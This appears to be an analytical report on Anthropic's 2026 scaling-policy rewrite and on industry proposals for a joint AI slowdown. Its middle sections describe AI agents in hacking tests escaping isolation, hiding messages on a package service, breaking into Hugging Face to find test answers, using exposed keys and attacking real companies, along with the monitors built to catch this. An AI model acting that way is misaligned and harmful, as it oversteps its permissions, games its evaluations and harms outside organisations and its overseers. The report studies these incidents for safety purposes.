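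Williams and Freund describe the main change as a new starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with a high level of future protection and could lower it if rivals did less. Now it starts with a lower level and will raise it if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead. This brings Anthropic close to the position held for a year by Google DeepMind, which also presents some protections as recommendations for the whole industry.

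### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic made three new commitments about competitors, two of which could still require a delay. If it has a "highly capable" model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no other developer is close, it must delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. But it may resume once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. A company in a close race, as Anthropic was for most of 2026, would rarely meet the condition for a delay.

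The other possible delay applies if every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety. Anthropic must then match their overall protection before it continues. This commitment is fragile because a single competitor that fails to qualify prevents it from applying. If there are five competitors and each has an 80 percent chance of qualifying, independently of the others, the chance that all five do is 33 percent. Anthropic would also need strong evidence about work its rivals keep secret.

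Under the third, more practical commitment, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match a competitor's protection if it is significantly better than Anthropic's own and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will not necessarily delay a release to do so. Williams and Freund welcome this commitment as support for a race to the top, but Anthropic itself judges whether the protection is better and what it would cost.

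Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks that informal pressure already does much to spread good practices between companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. This would explain how good practices spread without a written promise, but the pressure works only if the practice attracts talented people and others can see it.

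### Later versions and a threshold reached

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records these main changes:

- **Version 3.1, 2 April:** It clarified the threshold for automated research and stated that Anthropic could still pause when no commitment required it.
- **Version 3.2, 29 April:** It gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust power to request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers.
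- **Version 3.3, 26 May:** It redefined the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. A model now crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of a few hundred leading specialists.
- **Version 3.4, 8 July:** It revised the research threshold again, and reduced the number of employees who must receive completely unredacted risk reports from all regular staff to at least 200.

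The research threshold was hard to define. Version 3.0 described a model that could compress two years of progress into one. This could have meant doubling either researchers' productivity or the speed of AI progress. Anthropic chose the speed of progress, which is harder to double. If a normal year's work is equivalent to 9 times as much computing power, a year at double speed is equivalent to 81 times as much. Version 3.4 adds that the threshold isn't met if AI speeds up research but other factors slow it down by the same amount.

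Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing for the company's stock offering, in which Anthropic based the decision on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, not on what current models had done. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

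The old policy would have made this moment much more difficult for Anthropic. Its highest research threshold was close to the new one and called for security against theft by states. If a model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to provide that security, pause, or argue that a rival's conduct excused it. The comparison isn't exact, because the definitions had changed and the November decision concerned unfinished models. Even so, Anthropic withdrew the commitment less than nine months before it might have become very hard to keep.

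### Anthropic's explanation and Karnofsky's defense

Anthropic published an assessment of the old policy with version 3.0. The company counted as successes that the need to comply had pushed its staff to develop better classifiers, that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks, and that the approach had informed laws in California, New York and the EU. Anthropic has an interest in taking credit for these developments, but its claim about the classifiers is plausible because the policy would have blocked the release of Claude Opus 4 without stronger protections.

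Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act. Test results were too ambiguous for that, and US policy had shifted toward competitiveness. The company considered defining the next level of protections so loosely that it could easily comply, but decided this would undermine the policy's purpose.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, had been pushing for it since February 2025. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression that it would pause alone, but thought such a promise had always been a bad idea. He thought some competitors would see a pause as a chance to catch up, and governments might see it as a false alarm.

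Karnofsky's strongest argument is that the old rules made it harder for staff to assess risks honestly. A finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have stopped the company's main business, so staff were under pressure to find that it hadn't. Karnofsky didn't think they had made unreasonable decisions, but he had felt the pressure. He also thought the most useful goals were ambitious but achievable. Resistance to jailbreaks had been such a goal, and many departments worked toward it. Security against the most capable states was so far out of reach that it gave staff little idea of what to do next.

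One of the roadmap's goals was to build an internal method that found as many serious jailbreaks as everyone in the bug bounty combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company achieved this on 6 October, almost three months early. But Anthropic graded its own work, and meeting this goal, which it was only moderately confident of reaching, doesn't show what it would do if safety required a long delay.

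### The case that Anthropic broke a promise

The critics have good evidence that Anthropic's staff presented the policy as binding. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi quotes the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger telling a skeptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Some said the company was ready to pause if it couldn't protect its models from state hackers.

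Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argues that Anthropic benefited from this impression. He says the company and its staff used the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety, and argue for voluntary rules when governments were more willing to regulate. If he is right, Anthropic gained these advantages before the promise became difficult to keep. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, disputed part of this but agreed that early statements had made the commitments sound "much more ironclad" than they were, and that this deserved criticism.

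Habryka and Zvi don't think Anthropic should have kept the promise regardless of the consequences. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought the company was right to abandon it, but he still wanted it held accountable for having made the promise. Zvi gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it needed to rely on the new terms. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, denied that the change was a U-turn.

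Chris Painter of METR liked the new reports but warned that without clear thresholds, danger could rise gradually with no single moment that set off an alarm. The old thresholds had not provided that moment either, because Anthropic couldn't tell for certain whether its models had crossed them. But they did force the company to add protections when it was unsure.

Williams and Freund reacted negatively to the withdrawal at first, then became more positive. They considered three options for Anthropic: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the competitor clause when necessary, or drop it openly and add other measures. They preferred the third, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They still worried that Anthropic was now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that rivals would copy its weaker commitments but not its new reports.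 They also thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

### Whether an unkept pledge is worse than none

A pledge that a company won't keep can do harm. Regulators may hold off because they think the problem is under control, and safety-minded people may take jobs they would otherwise refuse. When the company breaks the pledge, people trust the next one less. On this view, Anthropic helped the public by admitting early that it would not keep its pledge.

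Whether a company keeps a pledge depends partly on what happens if it doesn't. Zvi argues that public anger was the old policy's enforcement mechanism, so Anthropic can't reasonably cite that anger as a reason to stop making commitments. Suppose breaking a pledge would cost a company $1 billion in lost staff, customers and goodwill, and pausing costs $200 million a week. The company would keep a pledge to pause for four weeks, at $800 million, but break a pledge to pause for a year, at $10.4 billion. If critics forgave every broken pledge, the company would have no financial reason to keep even the four-week one.

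The example also shows that Anthropic had options between an unlimited pledge and no pledge. It could have promised to pause for a few weeks, long enough for outsiders to examine the evidence, and it might have been willing to accept that delay. Karnofsky's objection that a unilateral pause could last for years is much weaker against such a promise.

His argument about honesty is harder to answer. A higher penalty makes a company more reluctant to break its word, but also gives it more reason to find that a model is just below the threshold. A stronger pledge can therefore make the evidence less reliable as long as the company judges its own models. Anthropic's November announcement fits this argument, since the company declared that it had met a threshold that no longer required a pause. However, the announcement was in a document for investors, where omitting bad news can have legal consequences,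 so the new policy may not be the reason for the disclosure. The problem would be smaller if an outside body decided whether a model had crossed the threshold. METR's closer access to Anthropic is only a first step, because METR can publish a disagreement but can't trigger a pause.

Anthropic could still pause without a pledge, and in November it paused the general release of new advanced models. In April, Zvi had promised to admit he was wrong if the company paused for an extended period and doing so significantly hurt it.

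The February rewrite did not remove any protection already in place. By then, Anthropic knew that the burden of ASL-3's classifiers and security controls was manageable, while security against states might have delayed it by years. The ASL-3 protections had also started as promises, and Anthropic kept them when the requirements were specific, the technology was within reach and a valuable release depended on them. The promises it withdrew were mostly undefined, and it had no practical way to keep them. A safety framework is therefore fairly good evidence of how a company will handle the next level of danger, but poor evidence of what it will do when safety would mean losing its competitive position.

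## Paused work and proposals for joint pacing in 2026

Five months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, both it and OpenAI paused some of their work anyway. Their AI agents had broken into other organizations' computers during tests of hacking ability. The companies also began calling for an industry-wide slowdown, a far greater sacrifice than a pause of a few weeks, but neither proposed to start one alone.

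### Break-ins during tests

The more serious case began in May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI was training an internal research model and had set up many of its agents to work separately and offline. The agents found that they could leave each other messages in a service that supplied software packages, and use it to reach the internet. One team noticed in late May, but the people who handled the service's outage in July didn't know how much the agents were using it to communicate. They rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the hacking tests, but by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

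Over the next few days, agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to a test. Of the tasks the agents discussed on the board, 93 percent were among the 198 (out of 898) that OpenAI's models had never solved. Many agents already had the answer but wrongly believed the grader required more, so they kept going without improving their scores. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, three days before an alert led OpenAI to discover that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI had not been running its usual monitors on these tests. It calculates that its current monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI (2026) also found that the agents had used exposed passwords or keys to get into four accounts on other services.

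Anthropic then searched its own records and found the three break-ins it disclosed on 30 July. Its models hadn't needed to escape, because the test machines were online by mistake. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how differently the models behaved:

- Claude Opus 4.7 got into a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and continued after recognizing that the company was real.
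- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems.
- An unreleased model broke into a company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported another case, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. This time the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

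### What the companies stopped

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for completing them. Each set of tasks, with its tools and scoring, is called an environment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describe the pauses.

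| Company | Work stopped | For how long | Status in late August |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Pause over |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | No end date given | On hold |
| OpenAI | Research that could run code or reach the internet | Varied | Partly resumed |
| Anthropic | Hacking tests by outside partners on unreleased models | Up to about five weeks, from 23 July | Resumed |
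| Anthropic | Its own hacking tests on unreleased models | "Briefly" | Resumed |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | Several weeks | Mostly resumed |

Neither company stopped training altogether. Nolan (2026) writes in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic paused "training of unreleased models", but the company mentions only the higher-risk environments.

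Besides isolating its research systems more strictly, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. When the monitor raises its most serious kind of alert, staff are supposed to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring needs about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it covers. *Will Anthropic slow down* (Heath, 2026) calls this a substantial tax, though it doesn't apply to everything OpenAI runs internally. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) gives outside estimates of $4 million to $15 million for the computing that OpenAI used to investigate the break-in. OpenAI hasn't given a figure for the cost of the delays to its research, which was probably much higher.

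Anthropic built a classifier that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test before the action runs, then ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked outside testers to run hacking tests offline by default, to have the model first try to break out under supervision, and to tell the model exactly which targets are off limits.

Anthropic had made a larger effort before it knew of any break-in. In April, flawed training environments were arriving faster than staff could check them, so it froze all changes to its environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments. That spring it also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. If each engineer costs $500,000 a year, three months of their time comes to about $19 million, not counting the effect of delayed features.

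Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments to test their effects. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, and none of the company's public models behaved as badly. A normal training run contains a much smaller share of flawed environments, so the experiment shows that the danger is real but doesn't measure how much of it the freeze removed.

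These pauses also protected the companies themselves. OpenAI's agents had gained full control of one of its research clusters, and few companies would continue as usual after that, even if they cared little about the public.

Outsiders could not have checked any of this. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic had responded to OpenAI's announcement by arguing that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behavior that might require such a pause. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks, so the pause must have started before Axios published that response.

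Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step. He wanted slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify, rather than "ad hoc decisions". He also said serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

### From a paper to four endorsements

The proposals for a joint slowdown came before the break-ins were discovered. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its codebase. It warned that AI might eventually design its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and that people could lose control of the resulting systems. Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same.

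The paper sets demanding conditions for a joint pause. Several well-funded developers in several countries would have to stop under the same circumstances, and each would need proof that the others had stopped. They would have to agree in advance on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a company that secretly continued could take the lead. One company could pause immediately, but Anthropic argued that this would mostly change which company led.

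In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. One of them, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing these tools before the government got involved.

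On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for slower development, and the heads of three rivals endorsed it within nine hours. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) lists them as Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind. Hassabis added that the details still needed work.

*Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) summarizes Amodei's three-step plan. Companies would first take in outside evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did, and METR's staff moved in that October. Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. The other two steps depend on other companies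 and governments.

### A limit based on prediction

A joint limit needs a measure of capability that every company can use. On 22 November, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed one based on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a text. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. The measure is the model's average error, or loss:

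loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

Each *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If it gave every correct token a 50 percent chance, its loss would be 0.69. At 60 percent, the loss would be 0.51. Perplexity is the same measure on a different scale. It is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 0.69 means a perplexity of 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

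Developers would agree not to train past a certain loss until they reached a specific milestone in understanding or monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. Reaching that loss would trigger the pause and reaching the milestone would end it, which answers two of the questions in Anthropic's June paper. Someone would still have to decide whether a company had reached the milestone.

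Pachocki expects major new abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test, which uses the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward. At the old rate, a model would take about eleven months to get from 0.70 to 0.68. At the new rate, it would take about seven weeks, so companies would have little time to negotiate the next limit after reaching the first.

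On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer replied by publishing his company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) supports shared measures and considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

But Kaplan doesn't think loss is enough by itself. Loss measures only pretraining, while models learn much of their skill at coding and science in the reinforcement learning that follows. A company that reached the limit could keep improving its model through reinforcement learning, so a complete system would need other measurements too.

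Loss is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does. If two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total error of 700, the loss per token is 0.70 for a model that splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and 0.54 for one that splits it into 1,300. Anthropic would therefore appear to be far ahead and would have to stop first. Companies could fix this by dividing the total error by the number of characters instead, provided they also tested their models on the same text.

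Cheating is harder to prevent. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z, but would do terribly whenever a Z came up in the test. If one token in 500 had a loss of 50, the average loss would rise by 0.1, enough to offset almost eight months of progress at OpenAI's recent rate. Larsen and colleagues still think a limit on loss would be better than nothing, but they prefer other ways of slowing down.

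### Checking that rivals have slowed

As an alternative, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that each company log all its computing work, including who ran it and on which model, and publish the share that goes to making models more capable. In their example, a slowdown cuts that share from 66 to 20 percent, and 51 percent goes to serving customers. The company could keep earning money from its existing models while it slowed work on new ones.

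A dishonest company could label capability research as something else. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic system isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but estimate that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6 percent. A company could hide some forbidden work within that margin, but it couldn't hide that it was still using 66 percent of its computers to improve its models.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* provides some of the information that joint pacing would require. It reports how the company allocates its computing power, how much of its AI research is done by AI, and how well people oversee its agents. Rivals would also need to trust these figures, but competition makes it hard to publish the evidence behind them. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most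 of the best evidence to avoid helping other developers.

### Trump, China, investors and a lawsuit

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists President Trump's opposition among the main obstacles, along with competition and the pursuit of profit. The White House doesn't want to lose the American lead over China. Companies could still slow down on their own without its support, but Amodei's second step relies on the US government to help coordinate them, and his third relies on US diplomacy.

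Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows, because Chinese developers would otherwise overtake them. If the lead were six months and American companies halved their speed while Chinese companies kept theirs, the Chinese companies would catch up in a year. Amodei thinks a treaty banning a few obviously dangerous uses of AI would be the easiest to reach, and that a speed limit on self-improving AI would be among the hardest.

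Investors may dislike a slowdown too. Altman said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Heath had already suggested that OpenAI's pause would have caused a strong market reaction if the company had been public. Anthropic went ahead and had filed documents for a stock offering by November, so it may soon have shareholders who object to pauses.

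Nine days after the endorsements, the Associated Press reported an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) summarizes the claim that the companies coordinated to slow AI development, which could harm paying subscribers. Agreements between rivals to hold back their products are generally suspect under competition law, even when the rivals have a good reason. Such cases often take years, so the companies will probably have to decide about pacing before they know what is legal. Pachocki's proposal may carry less legal risk if each company adopts a limit separately, which is how Kaplan describes it. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption to work on safety.

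### October and November

There is little sign that the endorsements slowed releases. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay, Claude Haiku 5.5 in early October and Claude Mythos 5.2 by 9 November. OpenAI followed GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra within three months. Outsiders cannot tell whether the companies would have released more without the endorsements.

Development inside the companies doesn't appear to have slowed either. On 5 November, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported an outside analysis that found Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. OpenAI's loss began to accelerate in February, so that acceleration can't show the effect of the summer pauses.

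Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November. The pause could reduce its sales, but it does little to address the danger described in the company's June paper, because Anthropic can still use an unreleased model to build the next one.

### Whether asking for joint action costs anything

Critics think the companies get credit for a slowdown without slowing down. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks* (2026) calls the companies' statements "lip service" that makes them look like champions of safety. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their appeal was either a bid for favorable regulations or an election-season stunt.

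The defense is that a company in a race can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still be right not to go first. Suppose two companies each get 8 if both slow down and 4 if both race. If only one slows down, it gets 0 and its rival gets 6. Slowing down is then the better choice only for a company that is more than two-thirds sure its rival will do the same. If a company that raced alone got 10 instead of 6, no amount of trust would be enough, and the companies would need a mechanism that catches cheating and removes the reward for it. Asking for verification is sensible in both cases.

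However, a company that intends to keep racing can make the same request, especially if it expects Trump or China to block any agreement. The request is therefore not credible until the company gives something up. Publishing loss curves gives up a little, since Pachocki acknowledges that it shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands. Letting in outside evaluators gives up more because they may publish criticism.

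The defense is also more convincing for long slowdowns than for short ones. OpenAI stopped some of its most important training for two weeks and still released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Either company could adopt a loss limit alone for a month, let outsiders check that it had complied, and invite the others to join. It would risk a month's progress, and its rivals would have less reason to doubt the sincerity of its September statements.
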